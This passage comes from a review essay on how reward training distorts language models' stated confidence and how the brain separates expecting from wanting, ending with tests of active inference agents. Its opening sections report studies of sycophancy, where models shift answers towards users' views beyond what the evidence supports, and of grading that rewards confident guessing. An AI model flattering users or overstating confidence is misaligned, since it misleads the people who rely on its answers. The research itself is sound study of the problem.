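Raters often like to be agreed with. If the user believes B, then B can earn the extra reward in the example because it agrees with the user. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) credits a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues with tracing much of it to human preference data.

It is reasonable for a model to move somewhat towards a user's opinion, because that opinion is evidence. If the model gives answer B a probability of 40 per cent, and a user who is right 70 per cent of the time on such questions says B, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 61 per cent. Sycophancy is moving further than that. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work which found that models move further towards users' beliefs than Bayes' rule allows.

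How readily current models yield to a user's pressure depends heavily on the question. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models with a user who insisted on a different answer. All eight almost always kept to well-established facts. On logic puzzles, they adopted the user's answer more often when refuting it took more clues. The user's tactics made little difference. Repeating the claim worked 15.0 per cent of the time, and fallacies and emotional appeals worked slightly less often.

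The penalised-reward formula would produce a pattern like this. With β at 0.5, a reward of 1 for agreeing raises an answer's probability from 50 to 88 per cent, but an answer that starts at 0.1 per cent rises only to 0.7 per cent. The pattern also fits a model that sensibly defers when it can't check a claim, so it doesn't prove that reward is responsible.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports much higher rates of sycophantic reasoning in models that handle images as well as text. When the user applied pressure through a plain statement, the rate ranged from 31 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, the most robust model, to 79 per cent for GPT-5.4-Mini, the least robust. In this study, the form of the pressure did matter. The tasks differ too much between studies to tell which result is more typical.

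Sycophancy and poor calibration don't always occur together. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model trained to be sycophantic. Despite the paper's title, the model's calibration error rose by only 0.006, which could easily be due to chance.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Rewarding correct answers can encourage unfounded confidence, just as rewarding approval does. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has no idea of someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it names a date, and no chance if it admits ignorance. Whatever the model believes, guessing is at least as good as abstaining, and better if there is any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading.

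OpenAI's post about the same research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The model o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But when gpt-5-thinking-mini answers, it is right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for o4-mini. A penalty of only 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

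Kalai and colleagues propose stating such a penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with a probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. (At 0.75 it should be 3, although the paper prints 2.) A model that abstains at the right times across many thresholds shows that its behaviour tracks its chances of being right, without ever having to state a probability.

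Changing benchmarks affects training only indirectly, through what developers try to improve. Training directly creates the same incentive to guess when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The incentive can be stronger when the reward is based on human ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this preference.

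### Scoring confidence separately

A developer can ask the model for an answer and a confidence *q*, and reward each differently. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use

reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

where *correct* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade predictions. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

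*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model therefore does best by choosing the answer with the highest *p* and stating *q* = *p*. In our example, answering A with 60 per cent confidence earns 0.36 on average, compared with 0.20 for answering A with 100 per cent confidence and 0.16 for answering B with 40 per cent confidence, equal to its *p*.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, A at 60 per cent would earn −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. Damani and colleagues also show that some other rules that reward honest probabilities can't replace the Brier score. If the penalty were surprise, which averages 0.673 nats for A at 60 per cent, that answer would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, again less than the deliberately wrong answer.

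Another plausible penalty fails differently, by rewarding the overconfidence it is meant to remove. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* suggests penalising the unsquared distance between the confidence and *correct*. For an answer that is right 60 per cent of the time, the average penalty is then 0.48 at a confidence of 60 per cent but only 0.40 at 100 per cent.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward by training a base model with 7 billion parameters, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. The last column averages results on six other sets of questions.

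| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second network to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

In the second row, the accuracy and the calibration error add up to 1, as they would if the model assigned 100% confidence to every answer. Its calibration error fell from 0.53 only because more of its answers were right. On the other tasks, where its accuracy hardly changed, the error rose.

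The calibration reward nearly eliminated the error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty without changing the reward helped much less, leaving an error of 0.34. But an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

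*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that combining the two rewards still creates a conflict, because the same update has to serve both. Its method trains a single network but applies a reward based on approval to the words of the reasoning and a reward based on the facts to the words that state the confidence.

### Whether the beliefs survive

These repairs suggest that the network still has some information about how likely it is to be right, even after reward training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training a model's stated confidence cut its calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose only from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent. The paper concludes that the pretrained model already had the information and that the training taught the model to express it.

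Researchers can also look for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether the model's answer is right. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to forecast real events. The model's stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe's. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a similar gap in reasoning models answering factual questions.

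Good calibration alone doesn't show that a probe can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 63 per cent of the time, a probe that always gave 63 per cent confidence would be perfectly calibrated. Damani and colleagues trained a simple probe on the model they had rewarded only for correct answers. Its calibration error was a respectable 0.10, but it gave a random right answer more confidence than a random wrong one only 55 per cent of the time. A full second network did so 66 per cent of the time. Some information about correctness therefore survived, but the simple probe recovered very little of it.

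Sarfati and colleagues' other tests come closer to showing something like a belief, which should change with the evidence. The researchers removed news articles from the model's prompt. In 23 per cent of the cases where an article had mattered a lot, the forecast changed but the written reasoning didn't. Changes in the forecast correlated much more strongly with changes in the probe's readings (0.57) than with changes in the reasoning (0.22).

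*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* cites a study that traced sycophancy to a network's later layers, where agreement with the user overrides facts the model has learned. One would expect this if the 40 per cent were still present and a later stage changed it to 83 per cent.

There is strong evidence that reward training makes a model's outputs a less reliable guide to likelihood, and fairly good evidence that the model keeps at least some of the underlying information. It is less clear how much is lost. A probe shows only that someone can extract the information, and the model may not use it when choosing an answer.

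### Outputs as actions

A good defence of reward training is that a model's outputs are its actions. If the walker takes her umbrella on 83 per cent of days, it doesn't follow that it rains on 83 per cent of days. Likewise, the 83 per cent for B is the probability that the model will *say* B. Reward should influence what an agent does, and Levine's correction to control as inference lets it do so without affecting the agent's estimates of the world.

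Users usually don't want calibrated outputs. The base model in the example answers B four times in ten, although it gives A the higher probability. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but its probabilities would then no longer match the text it learned from. In the example, a good assistant would always answer A and add that it is about 60 per cent sure. Its probability of producing A would be close to 100 per cent, but this wouldn't mislead readers because the answer states how sure the assistant is.

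Korbak and his co-authors would disagree with part of this, since they want a fine-tuned model to remain a generative model, partly because it can then give usable uncertainty estimates. But a developer can get such estimates from a separately scored confidence, or from a copy of the base model that she never trains on rewards.

The defence holds only if nobody reads the outputs as forecasts, and people often do. Engineers use the probabilities of a model's words to decide which answers to check. Sarfati and colleagues' model exists to produce forecasts. Most people who ask a chatbot a factual question take the answer as a report of what is probably true, even if they never see a probability. The walker doesn't mislead anyone about the weather by carrying an umbrella. But if a neighbour asks her whether it will rain, her answer is also an action, and it will mislead him if she chooses it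 because he likes good news.

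## Expecting and wanting in human cognition

Reward training changes the same weights that a language model uses to predict text. People also learn both what to expect and what to do, but Byrnes argues that their brains keep the two kinds of learning largely separate. Most people would like to find their wallet full of cash, but they don't keep opening it expecting to find a fortune. In *Valence & Beliefs*, he takes this as a sign that the brain has effective ways to limit wishful thinking, though not to eliminate it.

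### What each kind of error teaches

On Byrnes's account, the cortex holds a world model that constantly predicts the next sensory input. When someone who expected cash opens an empty wallet, she sees exactly what she should have predicted, and her world model updates towards it whether she likes it or not. Machine learning researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the data provide the correct answers without human labels.

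An agent learns less from a reward than from a prediction error. Suppose the cleaning robot picks one of ten corridors and finds no charger. If its camera has 1,000 pixels, a wrong prediction of the view gives it 1,000 corrections, one for each pixel. Its reward of 0 is a single number about the corridor it took, so the robot has to try the other nine to find out which would have been better. For this reason, Byrnes argues in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* that predicting and acting need at least partly different algorithms.

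Many reinforcement learning systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. Byrnes notes that the critic learns what it should have predicted, because the reward either arrives or doesn't. He still treats the critic as separate from the world model because he thinks the brain's critic centres on the striatum, a region beneath the cortex. So his argument about missing answers separates the actor from everything else, but he needs a claim about anatomy to separate the critic from the world model.

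Some actions also provide more information than he allows. If a hand lands three centimetres to the left of a mug, the error shows which way it should have gone. An agent with a good world model can also work out where other actions would have led without trying them. But in both cases the agent needs something besides its predictions to determine that the mug was worth reaching.

In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Roman Leventov accepts that systems almost always implement perception and action separately, but denies that this makes a unified view counterproductive. He compares the brain to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Anyone who studied the two networks only in isolation would miss how they behave together. He also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argues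 that perception has no point without action and that every action changes what we perceive next.

This is a good reason to study the whole system, but the comparison also supports Byrnes's position. One network succeeds when the other fails, so giving both a single objective would remove the opposition that the design depends on.

Leventov's better evidence is DishBrain, a 2022 experiment that connected living neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong. The neurons received predictable stimulation when they hit the ball and random stimulation when they missed. The researchers report apparent learning within five minutes, but not in control conditions. If the result holds up, predictability alone can train action, without a separate chemical reward. But the random stimulation indicated only that the neurons had missed, not where the paddle should have been, so it carried the same limited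 kind of information as a reward.

### How desires still reach beliefs

Reward doesn't train the world model directly, but Byrnes thinks it still affects what the model learns. Reward trains a person's choices about what to read, whom to talk to and what to think about, and those choices determine the evidence that the world model learns from.

His example is someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent. She can't just decide to believe it, but she can search for news stories about violent socialists and read the first 50. Suppose 50 of 1,000 stories about socialists involve violence. If she reads those 50 and 50 of the others, half of what she has read involves violence, although the true share is 5 per cent. A world model that learned only from her reading would be badly wrong, even if its learning method had no flaws.

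A more careful reader could avoid the error by remembering how she found the stories and allowing for that. But the reader in Byrnes's example also has to avoid thinking too hard about what she is doing. Her desire therefore distorts her belief first by selecting the evidence and then by steering her attention away from that selection.

He explains motivated reasoning in the same way. If doubting a belief would embarrass a person or make her lose friends, the thought of doubting it is unpleasant. She has learned from experience that taking a good argument seriously sometimes leads to doubt, so reading the argument becomes unappealing too, and she does something else. Similarly, an engineer who looks for flaws in her own design has to keep the unpleasant thought of failure in mind, so she is likely to stop early. Organisations sometimes give this job to a separate "red team", whose members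 want to find flaws.

Anxiety is an exception. A parent whose child is late may imagine one disaster after another without wanting any of them. Byrnes suggests that anxiety, like an itch, holds attention involuntarily, so each unpleasant thought is followed by another on the same subject.

Preferences can also affect how much weight people give to evidence they already have. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) models motivated reasoning as a distorted view of how informative the evidence is. Suppose someone thinks her plan has an even chance of success, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time says it will fail. Her estimate should fall to 30 per cent. If she prefers to think the adviser is right only 55 per cent of the time, she can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still lower her estimate only to 45 per cent.

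Byrnes describes one more route, in which the world model uses liking and disliking as data. The brain groups things by similarity, including similarity in how a person feels about them, so someone who dislikes a close-knit group is more likely to call it a cult. People who like a company may also think it less likely to have broken the law. Byrnes points out that this isn't always a mistake, because good qualities often go together. For example, a company that makes excellent mufflers probably makes decent tires.

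### What dopamine signals

If the brain has separate learning signals for reward and for sensory prediction, we should be able to find them. The best-known evidence comes from recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys, which Schultz, Dayan and Montague reviewed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). The neurons fired when a monkey received juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, they fired at the cue instead. If the juice did not come after the cue, their firing dropped. This pattern fits a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and expected.

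An animal can make a sensory error without a reward error. If an experimenter replaces its drink with another it likes equally well, the reward error is zero, but the animal has still wrongly predicted the taste. Takahashi and colleagues swapped two flavours of milk in a 2017 experiment with rats, and the rats' dopamine neurons responded to the change. So dopamine doesn't carry a pure reward signal, and the separation is less clean than the monkey recordings suggest.

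Researchers also disagree about whether dopamine's main role is in learning. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed the evidence and argued that dopamine produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning about it. They proposed that it gives rewards and their cues "incentive salience", which makes an animal want them. On their view, the brain separates wanting from both expecting and enjoying. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, they add that wanting depends on large and robust brain systems that include dopamine, whereas liking depends on smaller, more fragile ones that don't need it.

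The active inference researchers FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston proposed instead, in *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference* (2015), that dopamine represents the precision of an agent's beliefs about what to do. Their simulated dopamine responses closely resembled those of real neurons during learning. When they reduced the simulated dopamine, the agent performed worse but still learned, which fits Berridge and Robinson's claim that dopamine isn't necessary for learning.

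In models of this kind, precision controls how strongly an agent favours its best plan. If one plan scores 1 nat better than another, an agent with a precision of 1 chooses the better plan 73 per cent of the time. With a precision of 3 it does so 95 per cent of the time, and with a precision of 0.2, 55 per cent. Changing the precision doesn't change how the plans rank, so it can explain how dopamine makes an animal keener or more listless, but not how an animal comes to approach something it used to avoid.

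### The rats that suddenly wanted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, produced this kind of reversal. They trained 12 rats with a metal lever that slid into the cage with a sound. Each time, a solution about three times as salty as seawater then flowed into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. The rats found it disgusting and quickly learned to turn away from the lever. They approached and nibbled a second lever, which was followed by sugar. A third lever was followed by nothing.

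After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase, and they still ignored the third lever.

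Up to then, the solution had always tasted disgusting to them. When they tasted it later that day, they showed far more signs of pleasure than before. Several days after their sodium had returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution again.

This is some of the best evidence that expecting and wanting are separate in the brain. The rats presumably expected the same taste from the lever throughout, but their desire for that taste changed overnight. If a rat wanted whatever it expected, or learned its preferences from how often it got each outcome, it would have had no reason to change its behaviour.

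It also corrects the simplest version of Byrnes's account. No reward had ever followed the salt lever, so the rats couldn't have learned from reward to approach it. Robinson and Berridge argue that the brain recalculates a cue's attraction from what the cue predicts and what the body needs at that moment. The psychologist Frederick Toates had proposed something similar in the 1980s, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* likewise uses bodily state to steer an agent's choices towards what it needs.

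*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) expresses the idea as a formula that in essence adds the logarithm of a number κ to the animal's learned value. When κ is 1, the logarithm is 0 and the learned value doesn't change. If the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and sodium deficiency raises κ to 20, the lever's value becomes about −2 + 3, or 1, and the rat approaches it. But κ would have to rise only for cues that predict salt, because the sugar lever became no more attractive.

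A defender of active inference could say that the rats always preferred a normal level of sodium, and that once they were short of it, they expected the lever's salt to restore it. This reply is reasonable if the model stores its preferences separately from its predictions. But it requires the rats to know that salt would help. They couldn't have learned this from experience, because they had never been short of sodium before, so evolution would have had to supply the knowledge.

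The reply also implies that rats should choose other actions that lead to salt, since they could reason about those from the same general model. But Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which sodium-deprived rats didn't do so until they had tasted salt while deprived. So the sudden desire seems to belong to a system that responds to cues, and a rat may have to learn separately that salt is now desirable before it can plan to get it.

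Dopamine's role in this is uncertain. Robinson and Berridge found much more activity in dopamine-related regions when other rats encountered the lever while short of sodium, but activity doesn't prove that a region caused the behaviour. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond to salt differently depending on how much sodium an animal needs. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the most active regions in the lever experiment, had no effect on salt appetite. This may be compatible with the lever result, since an appetite for salt is not the same as an attraction to a lever.

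### Whether people expect what they want

The wallet example suggests that people don't usually expect things because they want them, but it is only one example, and fans and voters seem to provide many counterexamples. Before the American election of 1932, 93 per cent of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, while 73 per cent of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, warn that such figures don't show that desire caused the belief. Roosevelt's supporters may have read different newspapers from Hoover's, or some may have supported Roosevelt because they expected him to win.

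Krizan and Windschitl reviewed only experiments in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was. They also excluded outcomes that people could influence. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so she is right to raise her estimate of her chances.

Many of the experiments used packs of cards. In the first, from 1951, children knew what proportion of a pack were picture cards and said whether they expected to draw one. When one card in ten was a picture card, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. The effect was much weaker among adults in a 1953 experiment, where 61 per cent expected a marked card if it would win them points and 48 per cent if it would lose them points.

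| What people were asked for | Setting | Participants | Average effect of desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess at the outcome | Games of chance | 841 | Odds ratio of 2.26 |
| A probability or their confidence | Games of chance | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| A probability | Contests and other realistic events | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

An odds ratio of 2.26 would raise the share of people who guess a given outcome from 40 to 60 per cent. So desire clearly affected people's guesses about cards, but not the probabilities they gave. The effect on guesses was largest when the odds were even, where people could guess the outcome they hoped for without being less likely to be right. A guess is partly an action, like a language model's choice of answer, and wanting an outcome can influence it without changing any belief.

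Krizan and Windschitl also caution that asking people for a probability may not reveal what they feel will happen, since someone who knows that half the cards are marked can just answer "50 per cent". For realistic events, where people aren't given the odds, they found that wanting an outcome had a small effect on how likely people thought it was. This estimate may be too high, because they had to leave out two experiments that found no significant effect but didn't report enough detail. Results also varied between studies. In one of their own, people were too optimistic that a teammate would win easy trivia categories and too pessimistic about hard ones.

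Experience doesn't always remove the bias toward expecting what one wants. Massey and colleagues (2011) followed American football fans through a season and paid them for accurate predictions. The fans were as optimistic about their favourite teams after four months as after four weeks. This result challenges Byrnes's suggestion that people avoid motivated reasoning when they suffer directly from their mistakes, as when someone who wrongly believes they packed an umbrella gets wet. However, a small payment for accuracy may be too weak an incentive to have the same effect.

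### Good news and bad news

Another test for wishful thinking is whether people respond more to good news than to bad. Sharot, Korn and Dolan ran this test in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011). They asked people to estimate their own chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, told them the average person's chances, and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average was below their first estimate than when it was above it.

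Shah and colleagues replied in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the pattern is a statistical artefact. Suppose a non-smoker thinks the average risk of a lung disease is 20 per cent, and reasonably puts her own at half that, 10 per cent. She then learns that the average is 15 per cent, which is good news, so she should lower her estimate to 7.5. But Sharot's method counts it as bad news, because 15 is higher than her first estimate of 10, so she appears to have ignored a warning. If most people put their own risk below average, most of these misclassifications will make them look too optimistic.

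In Shah and colleagues' simulations, agents with no bias produced the apparent asymmetry, so the original comparison can't settle whether people update optimistically. Shah and colleagues also ran five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating, though they acknowledged that every available method of analysis had serious weaknesses. Garrett and Sharot responded in 2017 with further tests and still found optimistic updating.

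### Beliefs that have a value of their own

Active inference researchers can try to explain these biases rather than treat them as exceptions. Some of them model depression, for example, as a set of firmly held expectations. Barrett, Quigley and Hamilton (2016) describe a depressed brain as relatively insensitive to the errors that would correct its expectations, which could explain why good news often fails to help. But as with delusions, holding an expectation firmly isn't enough to make it a desire, because a depressed person doesn't want the bad outcomes she expects.

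In *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, Hyland and Albarracin give beliefs themselves a value. Their agent chooses the belief that maximises

appeal of the belief + α × accuracy − λ × KL( new belief ‖ old belief )

where accuracy measures how well the belief explains the evidence, α is how much the agent cares about this, and λ is how much it costs the agent to change its mind. If no belief is more appealing than any other, and α and λ are both 1, the agent simply minimises variational free energy and follows Bayes' rule.

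Suppose an agent is 30 per cent confident in a claim, then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The table shows the belief it reaches when α is 1 and certainty in its preferred answer is worth one unit.

| Cost of changing its mind (λ) | Wants it to be true | Has no preference | Wants it to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| 10 | 29% | 27% | 25% |

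When agents can change their minds easily, desire matters a good deal, and two agents who see the same evidence end up far apart. They nearly agree when changing their minds is hard, but only because neither has learned much. The model therefore separates wanting a claim to be true from finding it hard to change one's mind, although both look like stubbornness.

The model also covers the choice of evidence. Hyland and Albarracin had an agent choose between two pieces of evidence. One supported the belief the agent wanted but required a large change of mind, and the other opposed that belief but required only a small change. The agent chose the supporting evidence when λ was low and the opposing evidence when λ was high. If the supporting evidence also required the smaller change, the agent always chose it. This resembles Byrnes's biased searcher, except that the agent knows the content of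 each piece of evidence in advance, while a real searcher can only guess.

Hyland and Albarracin suggest that such biases are often adaptive, because changing one's mind takes effort and can end friendships. People may overestimate the risk to their friendships, though. Hyland and Albarracin cite studies in which American partisans expected their own side to react much more harshly to a dissenting view than it actually did.

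Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that her wallet is full of cash. If believing this were worth five units to her, and λ were 1, the model implies that she would believe it with 60 per cent confidence until she opened the wallet. People don't do this, and the model can explain why if it distinguishes the value of having the money from the value of believing that one has it. A false belief about the wallet soon leads to embarrassment at a till, but a false belief about politics may never harm the person who holds it.

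That distinction keeps the model plausible, but it doesn't explain what stops people from choosing whatever belief feels best. One answer from active inference is that evolution gave us expectations about our internal states that help us survive. *Irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking* expresses doubt that such expectations would be enough. Hyland and Albarracin haven't yet tested their model on human data, and it could fit almost any bias if modelers have enough freedom to set how appealing each belief is.

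Their model keeps beliefs and preferences in separate components, and Hyland has drawn the same distinction elsewhere. He and Byrnes therefore agree on more than their vocabulary suggests. Both describe a mind in which beliefs and desires are separate but desires sometimes distort beliefs.

### Whether machines should copy the brain

The brain seems to separate expecting from wanting fairly well but not completely. The salt experiment is strong evidence that an animal's desire can change while its prediction stays the same. The card experiments suggest that wanting something has little direct effect on how likely people think it is, at least when they know the odds. But dopamine neurons respond to some sensory errors as well as to reward, and people's preferences affect what they look at and whom they trust.

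The separation between expecting and wanting in people is, by itself, a weak reason to build machines the same way. Evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction, using cells and a limited supply of energy, and a designer has other aims and materials. People can do science, which is useful evidence that a system with this separation can work, but it doesn't show that a more unified system would fail.

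Byrnes's argument about errors is a better reason because it applies to any agent that learns from experience, biological or not. A designer who trains both parts on one signal either discards much of the information in the sensory errors or lets reward alter predictions that those errors had already corrected.

Byrnes doesn't think separate training would be enough, however. He argues that if an AI can use its full intelligence and motivation to decide what to study and think about, its desires will affect what it learns, as ours do. If it can't, he doubts it could do innovative science. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to see the value of accurate beliefs and learn habits that correct for most of the distortion, as careful people do.

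The dilemma is persuasive about agents that choose their own evidence, but a designer has more options than Byrnes suggests. Suppose the cleaning robot avoids the kitchen because the floor there is slippery. Its map of the kitchen will go out of date, and improving how it learns from its camera won't fix that. A person might not notice the same problem in themselves, but a designer can have the robot record when it last looked in each room, lower its confidence in old observations, and check the kitchen now and then whether or not it wants to.

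## How agents with a merged objective perform in tests

Tests of artificial agents give more direct evidence about how to build a machine than studies of the brain do. In *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024), Beren Millidge, who co-wrote several of the papers discussed above, notes that the theory is said to show promise both as a description of how brains and other things choose actions and as a prescription for how to choose them. It could succeed as one and fail as the other, since an accurate account of the brain might not make robots work better.

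It's hard to tell from tests whether a merged objective helps, because an active inference agent usually differs from the agents it's compared with in several ways. Besides having a single objective, it gets credit for gaining information, and its designers have often given it a model whose structure suits the task. If it does better, any of these could be the reason.

### The engineering case for one computation

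De Vries bases his case on the conditions in which robots have to work. A self-driving car may have a few tens of milliseconds to predict the path of an oncoming vehicle. Data from its sensors arrives at different times, and a sensor may fail. A drone that tracks more objects has less computing power for each, and less still as its battery runs down. The number of objects to track also changes, perhaps from two road users to twenty. An engineer can't prepare a separate program for every combination of these conditions.

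He proposes writing the agent's whole model as a factor graph, a network in which each node holds one piece of the model and exchanges messages with its neighbours. A node recalculates only when an incoming message changes. If time runs out, the agent acts on the estimates it has. If power runs low, the nodes exchange fewer messages and the estimates become rougher. If a camera fails, the damage can be confined to the part of the network around it.

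A conventional robot might combine a neural network for vision, a planner that searches through possible moves, a PID controller for the motors and a reinforcement learning algorithm, each with its own software. In de Vries's design, all of these reduce to one type of message calculation. He suggests that engineers could therefore build one hardware element and repeat it as many times as the agent requires.

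These advantages would be useful, but most come from message passing rather than from treating goals like beliefs. An engineer could run a Kalman filter as messages on a factor graph and still pass its estimates to a separate controller. Many reinforcement learning agents also use one kind of computation throughout, as active inference does. Their parts for perception, prediction and action are all neural networks, trained by similar methods on the same chips.

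De Vries also argues that an agent needs full probabilities because a signal for surprise or novelty shows only that the agent is uncertain, not what it is uncertain about. The cleaning robot can't decide whether to look for the charger in the hall or the kitchen unless it represents how likely the charger is to be in each. This is a good argument for explicit beliefs, but it applies equally to a robot that stores its goals separately from its beliefs.

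He uses football to illustrate the gap between robots and people, and thinks a team of toddlers would probably beat the current champion humanoid robots. He may well be right, but that would be evidence against existing methods and wouldn't show that his would do better. His own robot football team, in which a robot that can't see the ball moves to get a better view, is only an illustration.

### A frozen lake with a moving goal

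In 2019 Sajid and colleagues compared active inference with reinforcement learning on a small, nine-square version of FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses a frozen lake to fetch a Frisbee. The Frisbee was on one of two squares and a hole was on the other. The agent scored 100 for reaching the Frisbee, and an episode ended when it reached either the Frisbee or the hole, or after 15 steps.

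Two of the rivals used Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each square by trial and error. One tried a random action 10 per cent of the time, while the other began with random actions and gradually stopped. A Bayesian reinforcement learning agent learned a model of the lake and explored by Thompson sampling. Each agent played 500 episodes, and the researchers repeated this 200 times. The Frisbee never moved in one version of the test and swapped places with the hole five times in the other.

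| Agent | Average score, fixed Frisbee | Average score, moving Frisbee |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10% random actions | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, fewer random actions over time | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

When the Frisbee first moved, the active inference agent recovered after one episode, while the reinforcement learning agents took about 40. The active inference agent recovered faster because its model started with a hidden variable for which of the two layouts it was in and specified what each layout implied. After one fall into the hole, the agent could infer that the layout had changed.

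The Bayesian agent instead kept a tally of where it had found rewards. Suppose it starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for a square, then finds the Frisbee there 20 times. It gives the square a probability of 21/22, or 95 per cent. One failure lowers this only to 91 per cent, and it takes 20 failures to reach 50 per cent. The tally grows with experience, so the Bayesian agent in the test needed more episodes to adapt after each swap.

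A reinforcement learning agent can also have a variable for the layout. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian agent might have done as well with additional design choices. They also tested the agents on the fixed lake with matching goals, converting the rewards into preferences. With a reward of 100 for the Frisbee and a penalty of 100 for the hole, the Bayesian agent scored 99.8 and the active inference agent 99.5. When there was a penalty for the hole but no reward for the Frisbee, both agents avoided both squares until time ran out. This experiment therefore gives little evidence that the objective itself made a difference.

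The value an active inference agent places on information is easier to see when it has no preferences. In that case, the agent reached the Frisbee only half the time, because falling into the hole was an equally good way to find out where the Frisbee was. When it had to learn what each square contained, it covered the unexplored squares without revisiting any. A Q-learning agent without rewards went round in circles. But the Bayesian agent also kept exploring without rewards, and reached the Frisbee almost as often as an active inference agent without preferences (40 per cent of the time against 44, in a shorter run).

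When Sajid and colleagues let the active inference agent learn both its preferences and the layout of the lake, the agent kept falling into the hole, and after five trials headed straight for it.

Cullen and colleagues ran a cleaner test of exploration in 2018 with the video game *Doom*. Active inference agents did better than otherwise similar agents without the term for information. This is evidence that the term can help, but a reward-maximising agent could also have used it as a bonus.

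### Soft goals, hard goals and intermediate goals

Converting rewards into preferences assumes that someone has already chosen good rewards. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested different ways for a designer to write the preferences. Their agents also moved on nine squares, but without holes, and had to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. The agents could observe which square they were on but had to learn what their moves did. Of the 256 possible plans of four moves, only six reached the goal.

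A *hard* goal put nearly all the preferred probability on a single square, while a *soft* goal spread it across squares according to their distance from the target. Some agents had only the final goal, while others had intermediate goals, with a preferred location for each step of one route. Ten agents of each kind played 200 episodes.

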